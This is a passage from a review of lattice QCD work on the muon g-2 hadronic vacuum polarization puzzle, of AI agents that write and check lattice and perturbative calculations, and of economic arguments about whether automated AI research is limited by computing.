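HVP = (αm_μ/3π)² ∫ ds K(s) R(s)/s².

Here α is the strength of electromagnetism, about 1/137, and s is the square of the collision energy. K is a known function that varies slowly, and R is the rate of producing hadrons relative to the theoretical rate for pairs of muons. The factor 1/s² gives most weight to low energies, where the collisions mainly produce pairs of pions. These pairs supply 73 per cent of HVP, mostly at energies near the mass of the rho meson, 0.77 GeV. Measuring their rate 1 per cent too low therefore makes the calculated HVP about 50 units too small.

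The lattice version, as Alexandrou and colleagues write it, is an integral over time from zero to infinity:

HVP = 2α² ∫ dt t² k(m_μt) V(t).

V(t) is the correlator of the quarks' electric current with itself at two times separated by t. The known function k grows as the square of its argument at first and then levels off at one, so the weight on V(t) keeps growing while V(t) falls exponentially. This formula needs no collision data, but its result should agree with the one calculated from collision data, because V(t) is a sum of terms exp(−Et) over all energies E, and R fixes the size of each term.

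*The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (Aoyama, Asmussen and colleagues, 2020), the first White Paper, used collision data to put the leading HVP term at 6,931 ± 40. The resulting prediction was 249 ± 48 below the 2023 experimental average, a gap of about five standard deviations. The HVP term would have had to be 3.6 per cent larger to close the gap, so a lattice calculation needed an error of about 0.9 per cent to separate the two values by four standard deviations. BMW's 2017 calculation had an error of about 2.6 per cent, too large to decide between them. Matching the present experimental error of 14.5 would take a precision of 0.2 per cent.

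*BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment* (Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues, 2026) describes three ranges of t, each with different difficulties. Below about 0.4 fm, grid errors include logarithms of the lattice spacing, which complicate the continuum limit, but the statistical errors are small enough to determine which extrapolation fits. At intermediate times the extrapolation is simple and the noise is low. At long times noise swamps the correlator, much as it does for a nucleon, and the result becomes sensitive to the size of the box. Times beyond 2.8 fm contribute about 5 per cent of HVP but a significant part of its error.

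At this precision, physicists also have to include electromagnetism between quarks and the mass difference between up and down quarks. They need an accurate lattice spacing because the weight depends on time in units set by the muon's mass, so with the wrong spacing they would apply the weight at the wrong times.

### BMW's result of 2020

The largest error in BMW's 2017 calculation came from correcting for the finite size of its 6 fm boxes. The group therefore simulated boxes 11 fm wide, where the finite-size effect is much smaller because it shrinks exponentially with box size. Better algorithms allowed more samples, and an exact treatment of the quark matrix's low modes cut the noise further. The group used the mass of the Ω baryon to determine the lattice spacing more accurately, and calculated all the corrections for electromagnetism and the quark mass difference. Together these changes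 reduced the total error by a factor of 3.4.

BMW obtained 7,075 ± 55. *Theoretical summary of Moriond 2022* (2022) put this result about 140 units, or 2 per cent, above the estimates from collision data. With BMW's value, the predicted anomaly was within about two standard deviations of the measured value.

BMW's value was weak evidence by itself against the collision data, because it was only 2.1 standard deviations above the value in the 2020 White Paper. It was also the only lattice calculation with an error below 1 per cent, so a single unnoticed systematic error could have explained the difference. The White Paper's value remained the reference. When Fermilab's first result confirmed Brookhaven's in 2021, physicists found a discrepancy of 4.2 standard deviations between the measurements and the White Paper's prediction.

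### Checking one window of time

Other groups could test BMW's result without repeating the whole calculation. In 2018 the RBC and UKQCD collaborations had proposed dividing the integral into windows, by multiplying the weight by functions that switch on and off smoothly at chosen times. The window from 0.4 to 1.0 fm avoids the logarithms at short times and most of the noise at long ones. Physicists can also convert the window's weight into a function of energy and apply it to the collision data, which gives the same quantity to compare with the lattice result.

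In their 2023 update, RBC and UKQCD obtained 2,356 ± 8 for this window, compared with 2,294 ± 14 from the older collision data. The difference of 62 is less than half BMW's difference of 144 for the whole of HVP, but it is more significant, at 3.8 standard deviations instead of 2.1, because both errors are much smaller.

BMW, the Mainz group and Alexandrou's collaboration also found values well above those from the data. The groups used different formulations of quarks, including staggered, domain-wall and Wilson quarks, so a common grid error was unlikely to explain the high values. The later groups knew BMW's answer, public since 2020, but several of them blinded their analyses. The window comparison also narrowed the source of the conflict, because the window is most sensitive to energies near the rho mass.

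### CMD-3 and the second White Paper

The collision experiments already disagreed near the rho mass in 2020. The BaBar experiment in California had found a higher rate for pion pairs than KLOE in Italy, and the first White Paper enlarged its error to allow for this. In 2023 the CMD-3 experiment at the VEPP-2000 collider in Novosibirsk reported an even higher rate. Its result disagreed with KLOE's by more than five standard deviations, and also with that of its predecessor, CMD-2. Using CMD-3's data in place of the older measurements gives an HVP close to the lattice values.

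Aliberti and colleagues concluded that they could no longer meaningfully average the collision data, and found no scientific grounds for discarding any of the experiments. They therefore gave no data-based value and took the leading term, 7,132 ± 61, from lattice calculations alone. Hertzog and Hoferichter count 17 papers from eight collaborations behind this number, although only three groups had calculated nearly all of HVP. Five ways of combining the results gave similar averages.

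The gap between experiment and prediction fell from 249 to 38 ± 63. Nearly all of the drop came from the leading HVP term, which had risen by 201, five times its stated error in 2020. The new prediction is less precise than the old one, so undiscovered particles could contribute more than the small gap suggests. A contribution of 100 units would be only one standard deviation from the gap of 38.

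The White Paper appeared on 28 May 2025, six days before Fermilab announced its final measurement, and its prediction did not change afterwards, so nobody could have adjusted it to match the final number. This was only a partial safeguard, because Fermilab's 2021 and 2023 results had already shown roughly where that number would fall.

The calculation took five years to displace the established estimate. In that time independent groups confirmed the higher value, first for one window of the integral and then for nearly all of it. But Aliberti and colleagues set the data aside because the experiments disagreed with each other, not because they disagreed with the lattice results. If CMD-3 had agreed with KLOE, the Theory Initiative would have had to choose between two internally consistent estimates, and the agreement among lattice groups might not have been enough to displace the established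 one.

### The hybrid calculation and newer totals

In 2024 BMW and DMZ, a group that specializes in collision data, completed a more precise calculation. They added a grid of 128³ × 192 points with a spacing of 0.048 fm. It had 403 million points, about 190 times as many as the grid that DESY physicists had considered realistic in 2003. They took the continuum limit separately for each window. They calculated the contribution up to 2.8 fm on the lattice and used collision data for the rest.

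This hybrid approach uses the experimental data for times beyond 2.8 fm, which depend mostly on energies well below the rho mass, where the experiments agree with each other and with the lattice. The two groups still allowed for the difference between BaBar and KLOE, and for the effect of including or leaving out CMD-3. These allowances doubled the error on the late-time part but hardly changed the total error.

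According to Stokes and colleagues, the hybrid result is 76 ± 52 higher than BMW's 2020 value, which puts it at about 7,150. They give its error as 0.45 per cent; the version Nature published in 2026 gives 0.48 per cent. The predicted anomaly is half a standard deviation from experiment. The increase since 2020 could be due to chance, but BMW had also changed how it set the lattice spacing, fitted the data and handled late times.

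Alexandrou and colleagues published another total in October 2026. Their 7,149 ± 81 is 2.4 standard deviations above the 2020 White Paper's value. It is not fully independent of the earlier lattice results, because it uses the 2025 White Paper's correction for electromagnetism and the quark mass difference. Without that correction, they got 7,200 ± 69 with one of their two conventions for setting the scale and 7,148 ± 74 with the other.

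| Source | Method | Leading HVP term |
|---|---|---|
| Aoyama and colleagues (2020) | Collision data | 6,931 ± 40 |
| BMW (2020) | Lattice | 7,075 ± 55 |
| Aliberti and colleagues (2025) | Average of lattice results | 7,132 ± 61 |
| BMW/DMZ (2024–26) | Lattice, with collision data beyond 2.8 fm | about 7,150 ± 34 |
| Alexandrou and colleagues (2026) | Lattice, with one correction from the 2025 White Paper | 7,149 ± 81 |
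| Value needed to match experiment exactly | – | about 7,170 |

The Fermilab Lattice, HPQCD and MILC collaborations have published a calculation of the main light-quark contribution over all times, the largest part of the hadronic vacuum polarization (HVP). Their work is among the 17 papers used in the 2025 average.

The same conflict appears in the next-order term. Beltran, Conigli and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 from lattice QCD*, obtained −101.6 ± 0.6, which is 4.6 standard deviations from estimates based on collision data other than CMD-3's. Both terms depend on the same correlator, with different weights. An error in the correlator would affect both, so the result does not independently confirm the leading term.

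### The conflict among collision experiments

Quanta Magazine's *Physicists Solve a Muon Mystery. Now, Old Results Don’t Add Up* (2026) describes how the puzzle has moved from the muon to the older collision experiments. The newest evidence is BaBar's second measurement of the pion-pair rate, published in November 2026, which uses all of the experiment's data instead of half.

BaBar's collider ran at energies near 10.6 GeV, far above the rho mass. But an electron or positron sometimes emits an energetic photon just before the collision. If the photon carries energy E, the square of the remaining collision energy is

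s′ = s × (1 − 2E/√s).

A photon of 5.26 GeV, for example, leaves 0.77 GeV. BaBar could therefore cover the whole range of low energies without changing its beams. In *A New Precise Measurement of the $e^+e^-\to\pi^+\pi^-(\gamma)$ Cross Section*, Lees, Poireau and colleagues (2026) divided the number of pion pairs by the number of muon pairs at each energy. Theorists can calculate the muon rate accurately, and errors in the total number of collisions and in detecting the photon cancel in the ratio.

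Pions are difficult to tell from muons. In 2009 BaBar identified each particle from its traces in the detector, which caused some of the largest errors. The new analysis uses the angle θ between a particle's path and the photon's, measured in the frame where the pair is at rest. The number of pions varies as sin²θ, while muons follow a nearly flat distribution at low energies and 1 + cos²θ at higher ones. The collaboration fitted a mixture of these shapes to 7.6 million events, so it could count the pions without identifying each one. As a check, it compared the muon rate with theory and found a ratio of 0.992 ± 0.007.

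In the new analysis, pion pairs between 0.3 and 1.4 GeV contribute 5,259 ± 52 to HVP, compared with 5,133 ± 38 in 2009. The rate near the rho mass is about 2 per cent higher than before. Between 0.6 and 0.88 GeV, Lees and colleagues found that their result differs by 0.9 standard deviations from CMD-3 and 1.4 from BaBar's earlier measurement, but by 4.2 from KLOE and 3.0 from the BESIII experiment in Beijing. The new result also agrees with recent lattice calculations and with estimates from decays of the tau, a heavier relative of the muon.

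This supports the higher values, but the history of the analysis calls for some caution. Hertzog and Hoferichter reported that BaBar's preliminary 2025 result was almost the same as its 2009 result. The collaboration then blinded the analysis again, improved it and arrived at a higher value. The second blinding kept the physicists from seeing how each change moved the result, but they already knew the preliminary value and the lattice values. Michel Davier, Bogdan Malaescu and Zhiqing Zhang co-wrote both the BaBar measurement and the BMW/DMZ calculation with which it is being compared.

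Extra photons are one possible cause of the conflict. Experiments such as KLOE rely heavily on a simulation program called Phokhara to correct for them. Lees and colleagues report in a longer paper with the same title that BaBar measured these photons directly. Phokhara predicted about 25 per cent too many extra photons close to the beams and left out events with two extra photons. BaBar's result is not very sensitive to these errors, because BaBar keeps events with extra photons and most of the effect cancels in the ratio of pions to muons.

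CMD-3 also found that simulations treating the pion as a point could not reproduce the difference between the forward and backward directions in which pions emerge, but calculations that allowed for the pion's internal structure could. The effect cancels in the sum over all directions, so it does not change CMD-3's total rate. Related effects might change the rates measured by KLOE, BESIII and BaBar, which rely on an emitted photon. Physicists are now adding these effects to simulation programs.

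Neither problem has yet accounted for the disagreement with KLOE and BESIII, which remains unexplained. The KLOE collaboration is analysing a large amount of previously unused data. SND, a second experiment at VEPP-2000, has preliminary results that are closer to CMD-3's than its earlier results were. New data should also come from BESIII and from Belle II in Japan.

### What a fourfold improvement would take

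The error on the prediction is still about four times the experimental error. *Isospin breaking corrections to the hadronic vacuum polarization with stochastic coordinate sampling* (2026) gives the error from hadronic vacuum polarization as 523 parts per billion, out of a total of about 530. If the error were purely statistical, reducing it fourfold would take 16 times as many independent samples.

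To match the experiment's precision, lattice groups need more than additional samples of the usual kind. The error on the correction for electromagnetism and the quark mass difference is by itself more than twice the experimental error, and reducing it requires calculating extra correlators. The groups also need to reduce the noise at long times and control the continuum limit to a few parts in a thousand.

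Hertzog and Hoferichter think a single lattice calculation could realistically reach an error of about 35 units in the near future, and they expect combining results from different groups to reduce the error further. They say lattice physicists will need sustained funding for computing to match the experimental precision. Lattice groups are investigating differences among their current results, which are largest when they use the pion's decay constant to set the lattice spacing.

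If physicists resolve the conflict in the collision data, a calculation could again combine lattice results and collision data, using each for the times at which it is more accurate, as BMW and DMZ did for late times. Before CMD-3, estimates from collision data had errors as small as 24, without an allowance for the disagreement between BaBar and KLOE.

MUonE, a planned experiment at CERN, would provide a third route by measuring how muons scatter off electrons. Its 2025 test run aimed for statistical and systematic errors of 20 per cent each, so the experiment is still far from the precision of the other two routes.

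## The people who do the work and the AI agents that now share it

The muon calculations took a great deal of computer time and years of work by physicists, who had to write the programs, check each other's analyses and respond to referees. In 2026 several groups reported that AI agents, programs in which a language model plans a task, writes code and runs it, could do parts of this work. The agents cut coding from hours to minutes and one analysis from months to hours, but the computer runs took as long as before.

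### Where the human effort goes

*LQCDMASTER* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of a typical calculation. Physicists define the quantity they want, design the computation, write a program with one of the field's software libraries, debug it on test configurations, scale it up on a GPU cluster and analyse the resulting correlators. Gao and colleagues consider writing the program the hardest stage. Each new observable usually takes an expert hours to days and three to five rounds of debugging.

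Much of the difficulty is bookkeeping. Each quark that the creating operator produces must pair off with a quark of the same kind that the other operator removes. The correlator is a sum over all possible pairings, each with its own sign. For n_u up quarks, n_d down quarks and n_s strange quarks, the number of pairings is

n_u! × n_d! × n_s!

A proton, with two up quarks and one down quark, has 2 pairings. A deuteron has 3! × 3! = 36, and a triton, made of a proton and two neutrons, has 4! × 5! = 2,880. A program with one wrong sign or index may run normally but calculate the wrong quantity.

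The analysis requires judgement too. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *LaMET-Agent* that some steps are mechanical once physicists have chosen a theoretical scheme. But the range of times to fit, the number of heavier states to include and the form of an extrapolation depend on the data, so physicists try a choice, inspect the result and revise it. Much of this know-how is in collaborations' internal code or in choices that published papers only summarize.

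Someone also has to keep the programs working on each new machine. Aarts and colleagues list eight simulation packages, including Chroma, Grid, openQCD and QUDA, and say small groups of physicists maintain them. The work requires a combination of skills in numerical methods, hardware and software engineering that other employers also want, so universities struggle to keep these people. Aarts and colleagues ask for stable careers for research software engineers, and recommend the Swiss programme PASC as a model because it pairs university researchers with specialists at the national supercomputing centre.

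Human work has often taken longer than the computing. IBM began the GF11 project in 1983 and had its hadron spectrum ten years later, but the runs took only about a year. The CP-PACS team worked for four years before its computer started up in 1996, and for three more before it had the final spectrum. BMW and DMZ completed their hybrid muon calculation in 2024, and Nature published it in 2026. Human and machine delays can't be cleanly separated, since GF11's designers had to build a computer only because none they could buy was fast enough.

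Other delays came from missing ideas. The scheme for giving each force its own step size dates from 1992, but more than a decade passed before anyone combined it with a good way of splitting the quark force. Machine time limited work that nobody could divide, such as generating a single chain of configurations, which would not have gone faster with more staff.

### Why groups merged

Three physicists ran the first simulations in 1979, and by 1992 the CP-PACS project had a team of 33, which is unusually large for theorists. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (Fleming, Hackett and colleagues, 2026) describes even a well-funded university theory group as a professor, a postdoctoral researcher and several students, whereas large particle experiments have around 1,000 members.

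Fleming and colleagues explain why lattice groups in the United States were an exception. Computers and their software became obsolete every few years, too quickly for individual universities to keep up. The groups formed USQCD to share the technical work, but each could still choose its own physics problems. SciDAC, a programme of the US Department of Energy, paid for common software such as Chroma. German groups organized themselves in LATFOR, and European groups recently set up EuroLFT to represent them jointly to funders and computing centres.

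Most collaborations formed around one formulation of quarks, because each formulation needs its own programs and algorithms. Aarts and colleagues name ten large collaborations that are based in Europe or have many European members. Each coordinates runs at several computing centres to produce its configurations.

Since the early 2000s, groups have shared configurations through the International Lattice Data Grid, which links storage sites around the world through a common catalogue. A group can find and download configurations that others have made, which saves machine time, but it still has to do the analysis. The European groups are now modernizing the grid and plan to add other kinds of data.

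Sharing also makes results less independent. Groups that analyse the same configurations share their random fluctuations and any flaw in how the configurations were made, such as a frozen topological charge. Similarly, a mistake in a shared software library would affect every group that uses it. Aarts and colleagues therefore consider separate collaborations with different formulations scientifically necessary, much as CERN has different detectors measure the same quantity. Merging more collaborations would save labour but leave fewer independent checks. But shared configurations can help to settle a dispute, as they did for pairs of nucleons.

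### An agent that writes the programs

Gao and colleagues' system, LQCDMaster, starts from a request in ordinary English for a particular correlator. One agent drafts a plan, another criticizes it, and a physicist can review the result. A third agent then writes and tests a program using PyQUDA, the Python interface to the QUDA library. Experts wrote guidance for the agents on operators, conventions and common mistakes. A conventional program, rather than the language model, works out the quark pairings and their signs.

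The group tested the system, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on 70 tasks, using configurations with 24³ × 72 points, a spacing of 0.105 fm and a pion mass of about 290 MeV. Experts had already written a program for each task. To count as a match, the system's program had to produce results within about 10⁻¹² of the experts' program on the same input.

| Type of task | Tasks | Matches | Expert's coding time | Agent's time |
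|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products of links around closed paths | 12 | 12 | 1 hour | 3.5 minutes |
| Correlators with each operator at one point | 20 | 20 | 2 hours | 4.0 minutes |
| Correlators with the quarks some distance apart | 10 | 8 | 4 hours | 4.5 minutes |
| Mesons interacting with a current | 13 | 13 | 4 hours | 6.2 minutes |
| Baryons interacting with a current | 15 | 10 | 8 hours | 10.9 minutes |

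Of the 70 programs, 63 matched the experts' programs, and three more differed only by an overall sign that depends on convention. The other four gave wrong answers, all for baryons interacting with a current, the tasks that take experts longest. They ran without errors and passed the automatic checks, and only the comparison with the experts' programs revealed their errors.

When an observable is new, there is no expert program to check the agent's against. Gao and colleagues had the agent write a program for one, a meson calculation in which a diagonal path of links connects the quark and antiquark. Physicists had proposed it, but nobody had carried it out on a lattice. The group compared the agent's program with a separately written one, and the two agreed within statistical errors. Both used PyQUDA, so the comparison could not reveal a mistake in that library.

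With DeepSeek-V4-Pro instead of GPT-5.4 as its language model, the system matched 56 of the 70 programs. It did better than with GPT-5.4 on baryons interacting with a current (13 of 15), but much worse on the corresponding meson tasks (7 of 13). Because the two models tend to fail on different tasks, comparing their programs might expose some mistakes without an expert's version.

The group also gave Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, the 20 simplest correlator tasks. It had PyQUDA's documentation but not the expert guidance or the pairing program, and it did not produce a working script for any of the tasks. This fits He and colleagues' view that general models lack the field's unpublished know-how, but because the agent lacked both the guidance and the program, the test does not show how much each one mattered.

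### How much time an agent saves

Gao and colleagues state that the agent leaves the production run unchanged. The work of solving the linear equations and the number of configurations needed are the same whoever wrote the program. If coding takes h hours and the run takes m hours, reducing the coding time to h′ speeds up the whole calculation by a factor of

(h + m) ÷ (h′ + m).

For the baryon tasks, the expert's time, h, is 8 hours, and the time with an agent, h′, is about 0.2 hours. A one-hour test would give an answer 7.6 times as fast, but a calculation with a week-long run would finish only about 5 per cent sooner. These factors are approximate because the expert times are round numbers.

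The greater benefit may be that physicists try more ideas. Gao and colleagues argue that physicists never try many simple variations on standard calculations because programming them takes too long. The diagonal path is their main example. They also used the agent to calculate the masses of several small nuclei, including the triton with its 2,880 pairings.

### Agents that analyse existing data

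In March 2026 Tan, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Extraction of Collins–Soper Kernel from Lattice QCD*, reported an agent that carried out an entire analysis. The Collins–Soper kernel, K, describes how the sideways motion of quarks inside a hadron appears to change with the energy of the experiment. Physicists need it to compare measurements made at different energies. On the lattice they calculate a function f, which describes the quark and antiquark in a fast-moving pion, at two pion momenta P₁ and P₂. The kernel is then

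K = ln[(H₂ f₁) ÷ (H₁ f₂)] ÷ ln(P₁/P₂),

where H₁ and H₂ are factors from perturbation theory. The formula becomes exact at very large momenta, so the analysis ends with an extrapolation.

The agent, PhysMaster, started with correlators from an earlier lattice calculation. It fitted them, removed effects that diverge as the lattice spacing shrinks, extended the noisy long-distance data with a smooth function, and calculated f and K. Tan and colleagues say this took a few hours instead of months and that the results agree with published ones. PhysMaster generated no lattice data, so the statistical errors of the earlier calculation carry over into its results.

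The agreement is weaker evidence than it would have been in a blind analysis, because PhysMaster's reference library included results from the earlier calculation. The agent got a steadier signal at large distances, out to 1 fm, by assuming a particular mathematical form for f, so the result depends on a model, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge. The assumption may be good, but the smaller scatter does not mean that the data contain more information.

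LaMET-Agent restricts the language model more tightly. Conventional programs do all the arithmetic, and the model makes only specified choices, such as which times to fit. The software checks that each answer has the required form before using it, and every stage produces a report that a physicist can inspect. Four published analyses of how quarks share the momentum of pions and kaons were repeated with LaMET-Agent, and the results were consistent.

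The evidence from these three systems is not fully independent. Miao, Tan, Muhua Zhang, Siheng Chen and Wei Wang co-wrote both the LQCDMaster paper and the Collins–Soper study, and Xiangyu Jiang worked on LQCDMaster, LaMET-Agent and PyQUDA. All three groups also tested their own software, mostly on problems with known answers.

### Perturbative calculations with built-in checks

Some lattice results need a conversion factor from perturbation theory before physicists can combine them with other calculations. Working out these factors takes a lot of algebra but no supercomputer time. At the 2026 lattice conference, Erik Lundstrum of Columbia University described three such calculations that used Anthropic's Claude models (Lundstrum 2026, *Agentic AI for QCD perturbation theory*). The calculations concerned decays of strange quarks, a difference between matter and antimatter in kaons, and a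 hypothetical nuclear decay that would emit two electrons but no neutrinos.

Lundstrum divided each calculation into short pieces of code that he could check separately, and told the agent to use established algebra programs wherever possible. He then checked that the complete result met general requirements. For example, some terms depend on an arbitrary choice in describing the gluon field, and this dependence has to cancel in certain parts of the answer.

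Each of these final checks exposed a problem in the strange-quark calculation. The agent made few algebra mistakes, but it made wrong assumptions where its instructions were incomplete. For example, it mixed two incompatible rules for the same type of matrix. After Lundstrum corrected these errors, the result agreed completely with that of a collaborator who had done the calculation without Claude. For the nuclear decay, he gave a new agent the files from the strange-quark work. It finished in a few hours, and the parts he could compare with published results were right the first time.

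This is stronger evidence than a comparison with answers the agent could look up, because a person had done the same calculation separately. But it may not apply to programs for lattice measurements. Perturbative calculations have many internal checks, whereas LQCDMaster's four wrong programs passed every check except comparison with an expert's version.

Fleming and colleagues want particle theorists to organize for AI as lattice groups organized for supercomputers. They propose shared access to the best models, common reliability tests, and shared records of what agents tried, where they failed, and how people corrected them.

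### A lattice definition of the Standard Model

In October 2026 an AI model led the proof of a result that more computing could not have produced. QCD describes only the strong force, while the Standard Model also includes the weak force, which acts on left-handed particles but not right-handed ones. (A massless particle is left-handed if its spin points opposite to its direction of travel.) Theories with this kind of asymmetry are called chiral, and physicists had no complete way to put the Standard Model on a grid.

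The most natural way to put a left-handed particle on a grid produces an unwanted right-handed partner. The overlap formulation, which some lattice QCD groups use for its exact chiral symmetry, avoids this, but its set of allowed left-handed fields changes with the link matrices U, which leaves an undetermined phase, exp(iφ(U)), in the integral over those fields. This phase has to vary smoothly with U, depend very little on distant links, and leave the theory unchanged when one redefines the charges at each grid point. Martin Lüscher found a suitable phase for theories resembling electromagnetism about 25 years ago, but the Standard Model's forces are more complicated, and until someone found the phase for them, nobody knew exactly what a computer should calculate.

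Craig (2026), in *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions*, constructs the phase by comparing the original grid with finer ones:

1. Use the links to define a smooth field between the grid points, and read off the links of finer and finer grids from it.
2. Change the original links gradually along a closed path, until they return to their starting values. The left-handed fields come back multiplied by a phase, Φ₀ on the original grid, Φ₁ on the next finer one, and so on.
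3. For each pair of neighbouring grids, construct a correction equal to the ratio of their phases.
4. Multiply the corrections together. All the intermediate phases cancel:

(Φ₀/Φ₁) × (Φ₁/Φ₂) × … × (Φₙ₋₁/Φₙ) = Φ₀/Φₙ.

Φₙ approaches one as the grid gets finer, so the product approaches Φ₀, the correction that the original grid needs. The corrections converge because certain contributions from the Standard Model's particles cancel, as they must for the theory to be consistent. The proof covers only fields for which the product of links around every smallest square is close to the identity matrix. Physicists expect this restriction to stop mattering in the continuum limit.

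Craig, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and a visiting scientist at OpenAI, described his collaboration with GPT-6 Astra in an OpenAI guest post, *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice* (15 November 2026). According to Newsroom America's *Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model* (2026), he had a strategy but could not prove it worked in every case he needed. GPT-6 Astra suggested how to carry the fields onto finer grids, showed that the comparisons converge, and led the detailed proof. The lattice theorists Maarten Golterman, Andreas Kronfeld and Yigal Shamir reviewed the proof.

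The proof has also passed a check in Lean, a language for verifying proofs. AI agents separately reviewed whether the formal statements match the mathematics they are meant to express. Craig tested a similar construction in two dimensions, and a second method, which does the steps in a different order, gave an equivalent phase.

Within weeks, other physicists had found a shorter route. Witten (2026), in *A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions*, credits Craig with overcoming the difficulties that had blocked the general case. He then describes a variant, which a physicist named Hsu had proposed independently, that leaves the particles in continuous space and puts only the force fields on a grid. It works for any chiral theory whose charges cancel in the required way. Each field has a weight of the form

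|det D| × exp(−iπη),

where D describes how the left-handed particles move through the field, and η is a number that one calculates by extending the field into a fifth dimension.

A computer could evaluate this formula in principle. But the weight is not always positive, so Witten concludes that Monte Carlo sampling would not work in practice. Physicists face the same obstacle when simulating dense matter. *Simulating a chiral gauge theory* (2026), which studies a much simpler theory, points out that in half a century of lattice work nobody had simulated any chiral theory with the exact symmetry it requires.

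Craig calls his construction "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice". He has not yet shown that it satisfies reflection positivity, a condition that lets physicists recover an ordinary quantum theory from one with imaginary time. Defining the full theory in continuous space is also an open problem, though he thinks OpenAI's recent proof that Yang–Mills theory exists provides the missing piece.

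## What the record implies for AI research done entirely in software

The AI agents that write lattice programs do not shorten the long computer runs, so they speed up a project only where human work was causing the delay. AI companies may face a similar limit when they use AI systems to develop better ones. Some researchers argue that this process could accelerate without more computers, because better software lets the same machines do the work of more AI researchers. Others reply that AI research needs experiments, which require computing power. The published debate appears not to have used lattice QCD as a test case. Lattice QCD is only one field, but its experiments have been computations for almost fifty years.

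### The argument for a software-only loop

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts from the fact that training an AI model takes far more computation than running it. A company that could train a leading model in 2025 could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies on the same computers. If each copy could do a human researcher's job, the company could do much more research, and the resulting discoveries would let it run more copies, or better ones, on the same hardware.

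Whether progress then speeds up depends on how quickly discoveries get harder. Suppose one AI system writes one paper a month, and two papers double its efficiency, so that the same hardware can run two systems. Progress speeds up only if each further doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last. If each takes three times as many, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and in this toy model efficiency becomes infinite after 8 months.

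Forethought, a research group, measures the returns to software research by r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. The research group Epoch AI estimated r at 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other software ran from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

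In November 2026 the evaluation group METR reported evidence from inside a leading AI company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

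In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculate that METR's estimates imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of an acceleration that large or larger by November at under 4 per cent, even in their most aggressive forecast. They expect that 2027 will probably bring AI systems that a company would rather have than the world's best human researchers working without AI, unless companies deliberately slow down.

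### How computing could set a ceiling

Economists describe how two inputs combine with a production function. Let L be the research labour of people and AI systems, K the computing available for experiments, and Y the pace of software progress, each set to 1 at its present level. A common choice is

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The weight α measures how much computing matters at present. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. With equal weights and σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the function becomes

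Y = 1 ÷ (0.5/K + 0.5/L).

If K stays at 1 and L grows without limit, the second term vanishes and Y approaches 2, so unlimited labour only doubles the pace. The same formula describes a lattice project in which coding and the computer run each take half the time. Even an agent that codes instantly can only double the speed of such a project.

When σ is exactly 1, the function becomes Y = K^α L^(1−α). The pace then has no ceiling, but each tenfold increase in labour multiplies it by less than ten. When σ is above 1, the pace also has no ceiling, and it grows in proportion to labour once labour is abundant.

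Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the ceilings for equal weights. The last column applies the same formula with a weight of two thirds on computing. That is Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of computing's share of research spending at AI companies, from the Epoch AI article *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. In a competitive market, an input's share of spending equals its weight.

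| Elasticity σ | ρ | Ceiling with equal weights | Ceiling with two thirds on computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 | 7.6 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 1 or more | 0 or more | None | None |

The ceiling rises steeply as the elasticity σ approaches 1, so a small error in σ can make a low ceiling appear too high to matter. Estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15. With equal weights, these correspond to ceilings of about 2 to 100.

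### Published estimates and their weaknesses

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies responded by greatly increasing computing per employee, computing must be easy to substitute for labor. This method gave σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which implies no ceiling.

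A second estimate replaced total research computing with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of the largest models. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more of these experiments.

Both estimates rest on only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing, so they set it to one third of training computing throughout, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, although the second estimate is about that number. The employee counts also included operations staff, and many of the wages came from job advertisements and salary websites.

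The choice between the two versions matters a great deal. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, runaway progress requires each discovery to make later ones so much easier that even a constant number of human researchers would have set it off. They consider this requirement fairly implausible.

Forethought thinks computing is less of a constraint. More efficient algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same machines, and researchers may be able to learn from smaller experiments. The number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has also fallen over ten years, apparently without slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought puts ρ most likely between −0.2 and 0. It gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year.

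Efficiency gains do not necessarily let a company run more experiments, because it can also use the gains to train more capable models. Experiments near the new frontier then take as large a share of its computers as before.

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for language models by dividing the growth of software efficiency by the weighted growth of computing and staff at OpenAI. Their figures give

r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

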